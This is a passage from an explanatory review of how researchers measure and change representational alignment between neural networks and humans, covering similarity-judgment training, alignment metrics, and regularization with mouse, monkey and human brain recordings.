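# How to raise or lower representational alignment between AI systems and humans

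## The question, and how a change in alignment is measured

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a neural network and a person, treat the same things as similar or different. A network that processes images converts each picture into a list of numbers, which is its representation of the picture, and computes its output from that list. The network treats two pictures as similar when their numbers are nearly the same. If the numbers for a dog are closer to those for a fish than to those for a fern, and people also find the dog more like the fish, then the network and people agree on that comparison. Alignment is high when they agree across many comparisons.

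Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study representational alignment. Much of their work measures alignment in existing systems, and a smaller part tries to change it. A network that represents objects the way people do may predict human judgments better and need fewer examples to learn a new category. Lowering alignment can also be useful. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that engineers who combine networks into an ensemble want members whose representations differ, but networks tend to end up alike by default.

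The question of how to change alignment took its present form at Re-Align, a workshop series at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The first edition, Re-Align (2024), asked contributors, "How can we increase (or decrease) representational alignment of an AI system?" Re-Align (2025) asked how to "systematically increase (or decrease) representational alignment among biological and artificial systems". The second wording is wider, covering two networks, two brains, and in principle a person whose representations drift towards a machine's. In practice researchers still adjust the network, because they can rewrite its parameters but not a brain's synapses.

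Re-Align (2026) then turned from measurement to what alignment makes possible. Its organisers named two areas, neural control and downstream behaviour. In the first, researchers intervene on representations to steer a system's behaviour. In the second, they test whether a system can reuse what it represents for new tasks. The abstract for ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* (2026) reports 688 submissions to the main conference on these topics, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024.

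### Representations, outputs and goals

Two systems can agree in their outputs, which researchers call behavioural alignment, without agreeing in their representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same ordered list by different steps. Similarly, two networks can give pictures the same labels while arranging them differently in their internal representations. But if two systems turn representations into outputs by the same rule, and their outputs differ, then their representations must differ too.

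Value alignment, a third matter, is whether a system pursues the goals that people want it to pursue. A burglar and a homeowner may have nearly identical mental maps of a house and its locks but want opposite things. Similarly, a network's high score on judgments about dogs and ferns is not evidence about its goals. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like representations could make value alignment easier to achieve, as groundwork for more targeted methods.

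### The odd-one-out task

Researchers can't observe a person's representations directly, so they infer them from similarity judgments, which people give as ratings, arrangements of pictures on a screen, or choices. The most important choice method here is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. For example, someone who picks the fern from a dog, a fish and a fern is judging the dog and the fish to be the most similar pair. The task doesn't need a numerical scale, which different people would use in different ways.

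The standard collection of such answers belongs to THINGS, a database of object photographs. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used 4.70 million answers that 12,340 online participants gave about 1,854 images, one per object. These answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects. The earlier release in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), with 1.45 million triplets, covered about 0.13%.

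The triplets are random draws, so most of them mix unrelated things, and the answers mainly reflect broad categories such as animals or tools. The answers are therefore much more informative about global structure (how broad categories sit relative to each other) than about local structure (which items are nearest neighbours, such as whether a beagle belongs next to a foxhound).

To score a network on a triplet, a researcher computes the network's representations of the three pictures and then the cosine similarity of each pair, which depends on the angle between the two representations. The network's odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets where the network and humans choose the same picture, and random guessing gives 33.3%.

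Accuracy is a poor target for training, because it flips from wrong to right at a single point and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Researchers therefore turn the similarities into probabilities. Write S_ab for the similarity between pictures a and b. The probability that a and b are the closest pair, which makes c the odd one out, is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

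The loss for one human answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network's similarities give to that answer. Training lowers the average loss over all the answers. Here is one triplet in which the participant picked the fern:

| | Dog–fish | Dog–fern | Fish–fern | Probability that the fern is odd | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.46 |
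| After training | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the three exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65, and 2.72 divided by their sum is 0.23. (Similarities can exceed 1 because training usually uses dot products, which have no upper limit, rather than cosines.) Three equal similarities would give a probability of one third and a loss of 1.10, so this network started out worse than one with no preference. It had grouped the dog with the fern, perhaps because both pictures were green. After training, the human answer has the highest probability.

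Loss can fall without any change in accuracy. Doubling all three similarities in the second row would cut the loss again, to about 0.07, but the odd one out would still be the fern. A falling loss may mean only that the probabilities have sharpened.

### The noise ceiling

No network can reach 100% on these data, because people disagree. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives cat, dog and candelabra as an easy triplet, and knife, table and candelabra as a harder one. It cites a best achievable accuracy, or noise ceiling, of 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point. The THINGS team derived this figure by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

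Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe one way to compute the ceiling. They used 1,000 triplets that 30 people had all judged. For each triplet, they removed one person's answer and checked whether it matched the majority choice of the other 29. They repeated this for every person and averaged the results, which gave 67.8%. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, use 66.67%. The spread between the three figures shows that the ceiling is itself an estimate. With 66.67% as the reference, a network that scores 50% is halfway between guessing and the level at which people agree with each other.

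Whether a network can pass the ceiling depends on what it has to match. In a separate dataset from 473 people, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored networks against the majority answer for each triplet. On triplets that mixed broad categories, individual participants matched the majority 61.92% of the time, while networks the team had trained towards human judgments matched it more than 65% of the time. The higher score does not mean that these networks are more humanlike than people, because training on pooled answers pushes a network towards the typical response, and individuals stray from it.

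### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with any data that yield a similarity for each pair of items, including ratings, screen arrangements and brain recordings. A researcher presents the same items to both systems and computes the similarity of every pair within each system. This produces two tables whose rows and columns list the same items. The researcher then correlates the entries above the diagonal of one table with the matching entries of the other, usually by Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. For the 1,854 THINGS images, each table has about 1.7 million entries above the diagonal.

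The method does not directly compare the two systems' raw numbers, so the lists can have different lengths and unrelated units. This let neuroscientists use it early on to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people.

The triplet above gives a toy example. Suppose people rank dog–fish as the most similar pair, then dog–fern, then fish–fern. Before training, the network reverses the first two pairs, so the rank correlation is 0.5. After training, its order matches the human one, and the correlation is 1.0.

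Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from one table per system, but it fills the table with dot products. It then removes the mean and scales the agreement between the two tables to a score with a maximum of 1. The directions of greatest variance in the representations dominate the score, so CKA mostly reflects global structure.

Rank correlation is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot optimize it. Researchers trying to raise alignment commonly train on one measure, such as the triplet loss, and report another.

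### Why the choice of measure matters

The measures do not always agree, and the 2025 Re-Align call reported "little consensus" on which of them best identifies similar systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a simple example in the position paper. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and a second system has the proportions reversed. Linear regression, which fits a map from one system's numbers to the other's, scores the two as identical because each contains everything needed to predict the other. RSA scores them as very different. The choice of measure therefore determines whether an engineer trying to make the first system resemble the second has anything to change.

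Even a single measure, such as CKA, can give considerably different scores depending on which of at least three formulas researchers use to estimate the statistical quantity behind it.

The more serious worry is about measures that fit parameters before they compare. Avitan and Golan tested one on THINGS. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a linear map that brought its representations as close as possible to the human answers. Then they picked one fitted network, used it to generate artificial answers with a human level of noise, and refitted all 20 to those answers from scratch. The network that generated the answers should predict them best, but it did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than 50% with 100,000 (a more typical size for an experiment), and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. The networks whose geometry the fitting had changed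 most were the hardest to identify as the source of the answers.

A high score after fitting a map is weak evidence that a network's own representations resemble people's, because the fitting may have created the resemblance. This matters for interventions, since some of them consist of such a map on top of an unchanged network. Without fitting, however, the networks' accuracy on human answers drops markedly, and a small difference in coding can hide information that both systems share. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that metrics with stricter constraints separated families of models better than looser ones. That benchmark assumes that models of one family should cluster together, which need not be true.

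Averages can also hide differences between models. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models with the same mean score may succeed on different images or account for different parts of the brain's response.

The debate over metrics may have drawn attention away from a larger problem, the choice of items. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages, which standard signal processing recovers without any of the models. Trained models beat plain spectral features by 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. RSA, CKA and a third measure agreed on the direction of the gap and, after allowing for each measure's own scale, roughly on its size.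 The proportions may differ for images, but a claim that training raised alignment always refers to a particular set of items.

### What a sound test needs

The first requirement is human judgments that were not used in training. Splitting the judgments at random is not enough, because the same 1,854 images would appear in both the training and test sets. In their 2022 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into two disjoint sets, so that the test triplets contain only images not used in fitting. Without this precaution, a flexible enough method can match almost any target, because in high-dimensional spaces some nonlinear map from one set of representations to another will usually exist.

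A second measure helps check whether a gain is specific to the first, preferably using human data from a different task. In multi-arrangement studies, participants drag images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they seem. RSA then compares those distances with the network's similarities. A network that has only adapted to specific features of the triplet task should not improve on this measure. Reporting scores with and without a fitted map shows how much the map contributes.

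The next measure is performance on unrelated tasks. Training towards human judgments can improve how a model organises broad categories while disrupting the fine distinctions within them, and accuracy on THINGS triplets would barely reflect this damage. Few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples each, can reveal both effects.

The hardest requirement to meet is a control that goes through the same training, on the same images and for as long, without the human information. It is needed because extra training can change a network by itself. For AligNet, which retrains whole networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the result with an unaligned counterpart and asked people to judge cases where the two disagreed. For the gLocal transform, a linear map fitted to human answers, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the fitting with answers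 that deliberately named an object other than the one people had picked. These reversed answers are an imperfect control. If they hurt a network, the content of the answers matters, but wrong answers might do harm where neutral ones would do none. To credit a gain to the human data, researchers need to compare it with training that is equally well organized but doesn't use human data.

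## Training on human similarity judgments, directly and by distillation

The simplest way to bring a network closer to human judgments is to freeze it and fit a linear map to its representations. The map turns each representation x into Wx + b, where W is a learned square matrix and b a learned vector. In 2023 Muttenthaler and colleagues compared three versions of this map, all trained to minimise the triplet loss on the THINGS answers but with different added penalties.

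### Naive, global and gLocal maps

The naive version adds λ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W times a constant λ. This limits overfitting but does not penalise the map for losing details that rarely affect the THINGS answers, such as the differences between animals. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, the map shrank the cosine distance between an otter and a warthog from 0.305 to 0.006, making them almost indistinguishable. Only 12.2% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, kept their nearest neighbour.

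The global version changes the penalty to λ‖W − wI‖², where I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. A map with W = wI would only rescale the representations and shift them by b, so the penalty measures how far W is from a uniform rescaling. This change alone raised the share of preserved neighbours to 73.7%.

The gLocal version also protects neighbourhoods explicitly. It minimises

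(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ‖W − wI‖²

L_global is the triplet loss. For L_local, a softmax converts the similarities between ImageNet images into probabilities, once before the map and once after it. L_local is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is smallest when the map leaves them unchanged. Because the softmax gives more weight to close images, losing a near neighbour increases L_local more than moving a distant image does. The constant α balances fitting people's answers against preserving the old neighbourhoods. The team chose α by the loss on human answers, not by performance on other tasks, and 0.1 worked best. The gLocal map kept 76.3% of nearest neighbours.

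Here are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14 with OpenAI's original training data, known as WIT:

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| 5-shot accuracy, average | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

In anomaly detection, a system sees only images from a class treated as normal, such as cats, and then has to flag images of anything else. The score is the chance that the system ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal image.

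The naive map lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points, yet it matched human choices as well as gLocal did. The gLocal map helped most where broad categories matter. On Entity-13, a test with 13 broad classes whose subclasses differ between training and testing, it raised 5-shot accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9%. On textures, accuracy rose only from 62.8% to 63.3%.

The local term may matter little. On this model the global map reached the same average few-shot accuracy, 69.9%, so nearly all the protection came from the penalty towards the identity. The human answers did matter, since performance on other tasks did not improve when the team removed them from the objective by setting α to 1.

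The method mostly failed on four older networks trained only on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. All four improved on Entity-13, ResNet-50 by almost ten points. But all four lost 5-shot accuracy on scenes, textures, and both the fine and broad classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images of everyday things. AlexNet fell from 26.4% to 19.1% on scenes. All four also got worse on every dataset in the standard anomaly tests.

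Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the linear map can succeed only if the network already encodes the concepts people use to organise objects. This is plausible because a linear map can stretch, shrink and mix existing dimensions but can't add information that the network has discarded. To change what the network encodes, researchers have to retrain its weights.

### AligNet

Retraining a whole network takes more varied data than the 1,854 THINGS images provide. AligNet (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, 2025) addresses this by distillation. A teacher network learns from human similarity judgments and then labels a much larger set of images, and student networks learn from those labels.

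The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, another network trained on images and text. The team fitted a linear map to it with the identity penalty described above, but changed the target. A THINGS answer records what one person chose but not how close the decision was, so the team used VICE, a statistical model that gives each object an uncertain position, to estimate how likely people are to choose each of the three pairs. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between these human probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities q.

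Suppose people would split 60:30:10 over the three pairs in a triplet, and the teacher gives 98% to their favourite pair and 1% to each of the others. The loss is 0.02 if the training target is the favourite pair alone, but 0.96 if the target is the human probabilities, so training on those probabilities makes the teacher less confident. After alignment, the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

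To produce the labels, the team first clustered ImageNet's 1.28 million training images by the aligned teacher's representations. They then built ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for all three pairs. Students trained on random triplets instead did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification, with a single labelled example per class.

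In the last stage, a student that has already been through ordinary training learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Its loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, plus λ‖θ* − θ‖², where θ* are the student's weights before this stage and θ are its current weights. This added term penalizes large changes to the weights, though all of them can change.

The team tested the result on Levels, the 473-person dataset mentioned earlier. Its coarse triplets show images from three categories, its fine triplets show three images from one category, and its boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy for ViT-B, a mid-sized network trained to classify ImageNet images, with the noise ceiling in the last column.

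| | Base | Linear map only | Distilled from unaligned teacher | AligNet | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Levels, coarse | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Levels, fine | 46.0% | 42.7% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Levels, boundary | 88.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The unaligned teacher, which had not learned from the odd-one-out answers, accounted for about half of the rise on THINGS and 11 of the 14 points gained on fine triplets. These fine distinctions must therefore come mostly from the teacher's own training, not from THINGS. Other students depended more on the human data. DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, fell from 51.2% to 49.5% on THINGS with the unaligned teacher but rose to 62.1% with AligNet.

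The improvement extends to tasks other than odd-one-out questions. On one set of multi-arrangement data, ViT-B's rank correlation with human similarity judgments rose from 0.06 to 0.75. AligNet students also tended to be more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to answer. For coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 with training.

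### How much of the benefit comes from people

AligNet also improved performance on tasks that involve no similarity judgments. One-shot accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the students improved on BREEDS, the family of tests that includes Entity-13, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then be tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the average gain was 5.6 points. Gains were smaller for noisy or blurred images (1.8 points) and for drawings and sculptures (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both.

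These figures compare each student only with the same model before the extra training. To control for that training, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second dataset, UnaligNet, by the same procedure but without fitting the teacher to human answers. Students trained on UnaligNet got most of the one-shot improvement. The aligned teacher added a small but statistically significant amount and produced the better student in 80 of 110 comparisons. For few-shot learning, then, AligNet's benefit comes mainly from distillation, with a modest contribution from the human data.

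The human data made a much larger difference to agreement with people. When an AligNet model and its unaligned counterpart gave different answers, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often than with the other.

The evidence for robustness is less direct. The team notes that the teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on AligNet, and that some students outperformed it on one of the four benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the human part of the data matters more for robustness. This evidence is weak because the teacher had also received extra training on well-chosen triplets.

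A student trained on AligNet alone, from random initial weights, gives a better idea of what the labels contain. It almost matched the other students on THINGS and BREEDS, but reached only about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The labels seem to contain much more information about how broad categories relate to each other than about the details that separate ImageNet's thousand classes.

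The team also fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS answers, without the teacher, under many settings. In almost every case, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the base model. Even on THINGS itself, these networks did worse than AligNet students, which points to overfitting. The team suspects the problem is the random choice of triplets in THINGS and the all-or-nothing answers. The number of answers is probably not the problem, since AligNet keeps most of its few-shot benefit with a hundredth of its triplets.

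Stronger base models gain less from this training. SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, still improved on most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but by less than SigLIP did. On the other out-of-distribution tests, the training had a negligible or harmful effect. If later models follow this pattern, the practical argument for this kind of training will weaken, even if the models' similarity judgments still differ from people's.

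Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe the aligned representations as more interpretable, because animals, food and artefacts separate clearly along the main directions of variation. That claim needs its own test with people, since better task performance would not be evidence for it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no significant correlation between any of three interpretability measures and either of two performance benchmarks, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

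### Judgments about pose, layout and number

The work described so far relies on judgments about what kind of thing an object is. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used judgments about how a picture looks. Their dataset, NIGHTS, has about 20,000 synthetic image triplets, each with a reference image and two variations on it. The images in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, and the dataset keeps only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed. Some of the same researchers had earlier used NIGHTS to build DreamSim, a measure of image similarity.

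The loss for one triplet is

max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where d_chosen is the cosine distance from the reference to the variation people picked, and d_other is the distance to the one they rejected. If the chosen image is closer by only 0.02, the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05 the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. The team trained with LoRA, a technique that learns a small correction to the weights and leaves the original values in place.

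The results are almost the reverse of what one would expect from THINGS. Fine-tuning reduced counting error in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also raised CLIP's accuracy at finding the shop photograph that matched a customer's picture of a garment, with its top choice right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%. The fine-tuned models did better in 16 of 20 comparisons in segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object, and in 27 of 36 in depth estimation.

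After training on human similarity judgments, a combination of three networks lost accuracy on six of seven natural-image datasets, by up to 2.9 points. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images that look alike may belong to different fine-grained classes, so moving their representations closer together reduces accuracy.

To test whether any extra training would have the same effect, the team repeated the procedure with equal numbers of triplets from three other sources. Training on THINGS made counting and garment retrieval worse, consistent with what the AligNet team found with direct fine-tuning. Training on BAPPS, which has human judgments of distorted image patches, had little effect, as did training on triplets built from ImageNet's class labels without any similarity judgments. These results rule out extra training in general as the explanation, but the NIGHTS images could still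 be the cause, because the images changed along with the judgments. The images are a less likely cause, however, because SynCLR, which had already trained on synthetic pictures, also improved at counting and retrieval after training on NIGHTS.

### Similarity that depends on context

All of these methods give each image one fixed position, but people's similarity judgments change with what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. People can group the cart with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because the horse is also an animal. When the context is a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe as the odd one out.

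Their model computes the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the two representations after a linear map and scaling to length 1. A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image, so each context can strengthen some features and weaken others. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity, and the training penalty pulls both A_c and the linear map towards the identity.

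For the original SigLIP, odd-one-out accuracy was 47.1% with no adjustment, 58.2% with a fixed linear map and 68.2% with context. The AligNet version of SigLIP reached 68.5% with context, so the earlier alignment added almost nothing. But for ViT, AligNet raised accuracy from 53.9% to 67.2%.

Born and colleagues made their triplets from an experiment in which people saw a central image and chose the two most similar to it from eight others. The team treated the two chosen images as the matching pair, an unchosen one as the odd one out, and the central image as the context. Because people had already judged the odd image less similar to the context, a model could score well just by measuring each image's similarity to the context, without any change in how it relates the three images to each other. The team acknowledges that the conversion may introduce regularities of this sort. They tested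 only odd-one-out choices, so it is unknown whether context helps on other tasks.

### Choices in practice

The choice of judgments probably matters most. THINGS suits tasks that depend on broad categories, provided a teacher or a strong penalty preserves the details, while NIGHTS suits counting, retrieval and layout, so neither is a general improvement. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) fine-tuned video models on people's judgments of how similar social scenes are. One model went from explaining 4% of the variance in human judgments to 16%, with no loss in action recognition. A loss that combined triplets with a match to the whole similarity table worked better than either part alone. Training on the human data also worked better than a control that distilled a language model's similarities.

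An engineer then has to decide how heavily to penalise changes to the network. If the penalty is too weak, the network loses detail, as in the naive map, and if it is very strong, nothing changes. The length of training also affects how much the network changes. In the NIGHTS experiments, garment retrieval improved quickly and then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the base model. It therefore makes sense to decide when to stop by measuring performance on a task of practical interest, rather than stopping when agreement with people peaks. However, a penalty can't make up for unsuitable data. The AligNet team found that direct fine-tuning on THINGS overfitted even with a heavy penalty.

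The remaining choice is where in the network to apply the loss. Most of these methods use a late layer's summary of the whole image, which is enough for retrieval or classification. For segmentation and depth estimation, Sundaram and colleagues added the average of the image patch representations, so that judgments about whole images could also shape how the model represents their parts. These methods may hardly change early layers. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the first five layers of their models on distorted image patches, AligNet training had changed accuracy by less than two points. Human-like judgments of blur or noise would probably require a loss applied directly to those layers.

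## Regularizing networks with brain recordings

Training a network on similarity judgments barely changes its early layers, but brain recordings give researchers a target for them. A judgment reflects the end result of perception, whereas electrodes, microscopes and scanners can measure brain activity at several stages along the way. Neural-data regularization penalizes a network during training when its representations differ from the recorded activity.

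Much of this work uses mice and monkeys, because recording many single neurons requires surgery. Animal data can align a network with humans only indirectly, to the extent that human and animal brains represent images in the same way. Most of the animal studies measure robustness rather than agreement with people. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when someone adds noise to an image or alters it to cause a mistake.

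### Copying similarities from mouse cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each while recording about 8,000 neurons at once in primary visual cortex (V1). V1 is the first cortical area to process what the eyes see.

A neuron's response varies from one viewing to the next, and the mice saw most of the pictures only once. The team therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the animal's pupil and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. They checked the predictions on 100 pictures that the mice saw ten times. Similarities computed from the predictions correlated at 0.73 with similarities averaged over the repeats, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single viewings.

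The team then trained a classifier, ResNet-18, on small grey images with the loss

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

where L_task is the usual classification loss. For each pair of pictures that the mice had seen,

L_similarity = (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_neural)²

S_neural is the cosine similarity of the two predicted neural responses, after subtracting the average response, and S_network is the same quantity for the classifier. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a given error there increases the loss more. If the network's similarity is 0.2 and the mouse's is 0.6, the loss is 0.24. If they are 0.55 and 0.95, the same gap gives a loss of 1.47.

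The weight α sets how much the mouse similarities count relative to the class labels. At zero, the network is an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on noisy images rose steadily as the team raised α, and at 20, the value they chose, the network lost only a little accuracy on clean images. The penalty could act on any mixture of five layers, but training usually concentrated it on a single early layer.

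At the highest noise level, the regularized network classified about 50% of images correctly and the ordinary one about 20%. Li and colleagues also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The table gives the median size of that change, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Source of the target similarities | Largest change to any pixel | Overall change |
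|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Another vision network (VGG-19) | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Similarities shuffled so that they no longer matched the right pictures produced about half of the gain. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on altered images. It reached 0.029 on the first measure, more than eight times the mouse result. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not know which aspects of the neural representation made their method work.

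### Other ways to match a brain

A researcher can also train one network both to classify images and to predict neurons' responses, instead of matching similarities. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) did this with recordings from monkey V1 in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. Their network was more robust to 14 kinds of image distortion, but its accuracy on undistorted images did not noticeably improve. Li and colleagues had argued against this approach because it adds a layer fitted to predict the neurons' responses, and that fitting can hide differences between the network's similarities and the brain's.

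Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, thought that the similarity penalty was too rigid. It forces a whole layer to resemble the few neurons that an electrode array happens to reach, which in their data meant about 100 neurons covering part of the visual field. It also misses strongly nonlinear relationships and, in the earlier monkey study they were improving on, it gave noisy neurons as much weight as reliable ones. (Li and colleagues had already given reliable neurons more weight.)

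Their replacement, Deep CCA, builds on canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of two sets of measurements that rise and fall together. Two small networks first transform the classifier's representations and the neural responses, and training then maximises the correlation between their outputs. The full loss is

L = λ · L_DCCA + (1 − λ) · L_task

where L_DCCA is the negative of the average correlation. With λ at 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3% for CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the visual system. The similarity penalty had reached 49.5%. But on the stronger ResNet-50, accuracy only went from 68.14% to 68.61%, and a λ of 0.25 or more reduced it.

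The next table compares the data and the measured effects. In the experiment in the third row, Dapello and colleagues used CKA to match a network to inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area where responses depend more on objects. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) note in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* that this matching also brought the network's pattern of errors closer to people's.

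| Recording | Neurons | Images | Method | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | about 8,000 | 5,100 | Similarity penalty | Noisy images | 22.5 points |
| Macaque V1 | 458 | 24,075 | Joint prediction | Distorted images | 9.0 points |
| Macaque IT | 188 | 2,880 | CKA penalty | Adversarial images | 20.9 points |
| Macaque V1 | about 100 in each of 10 sessions | 956 | Deep CCA | Clean images | 4.9 points |

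The tests differ too much to rank the species or the methods, but more neurons did not always produce a larger gain. Each row also compares the regularized network with an undefended one, which makes the gains look more useful than they would if compared with adversarial training.

### The pixel control

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) posed the most serious challenge to this work in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They treated each picture as a list of pixel values and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. These similarities correlated at 0.83 with those that Li and colleagues' method derives from mouse V1, so the neural target contained a lot of information that was already in the images.

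They then repeated the training with pixel similarities in place of neural ones. Raw pixel similarities helped somewhat against noise and one adversarial attack, but not against another. Next, they simplified the target to 1 for pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others. A network trained with this target was about as robust to noise and both attacks as one trained on the mouse data. Neither network resisted a further attack, SimBA.

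A network can therefore gain this kind of robustness without any information from a brain. With the simplified target, the network learns to treat near-copies of a picture as the same and most other pairs as unrelated. A slightly altered picture is a near-copy of the original, so it makes sense that the network becomes harder to fool. Attias and colleagues also found that their networks relied more on broad, smooth patterns and less on fine detail, where much noise lies. Earlier work found the same in networks trained on neural data, so both targets may work mainly by making networks less sensitive to fine detail.

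The result does not show that the two targets are equivalent. Raw pixel similarities did worse than neural ones, so the processing in V1, or in the network that modelled it, must have added something that the thresholds reproduce. Attias and colleagues also chose their settings partly by how much robustness improved. V1 is an early visual area whose responses stay close to the image, so pixels would probably be a worse substitute for IT, which Attias and colleagues did not test.

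Defenders of neural data do not seem to have replied directly, but two studies partly support their position. In one, Pirlot and colleagues found that shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of real ones on accuracy, but that real recordings protected better against mild and moderate attacks. Against stronger attacks, random numbers did better than real recordings.

The other study, by Guo and colleagues, trained networks to classify images while predicting EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, from ten people who had viewed 16,540 THINGS images. Training with shuffled or random signals also made networks more robust, but real EEG helped most in the team's best model. Across 720 trained networks, those that predicted EEG better were also more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. This link may partly reflect network design, because the networks spanned 24 architectures,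 some of which did well on both measures. Neither study included a pixel control, so Attias and colleagues' explanation can't be ruled out for either.

Robustness is a poor proxy for alignment. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two later areas of macaque visual cortex, V4 and IT. These networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were.

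### Brain-tuning with human recordings

Work on speech and language measures alignment with human brains directly, mostly using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on brain recordings of people reading. The fine-tuned model predicted brain activity better than the original. Researchers have since also trained language models to align less with brain responses, as in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026).

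*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) applied the idea to three speech models: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder. The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a brain scanner. For each person, the researchers added a layer to the model to predict activity in that person's voxels, then trained the layer and most of the model together to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

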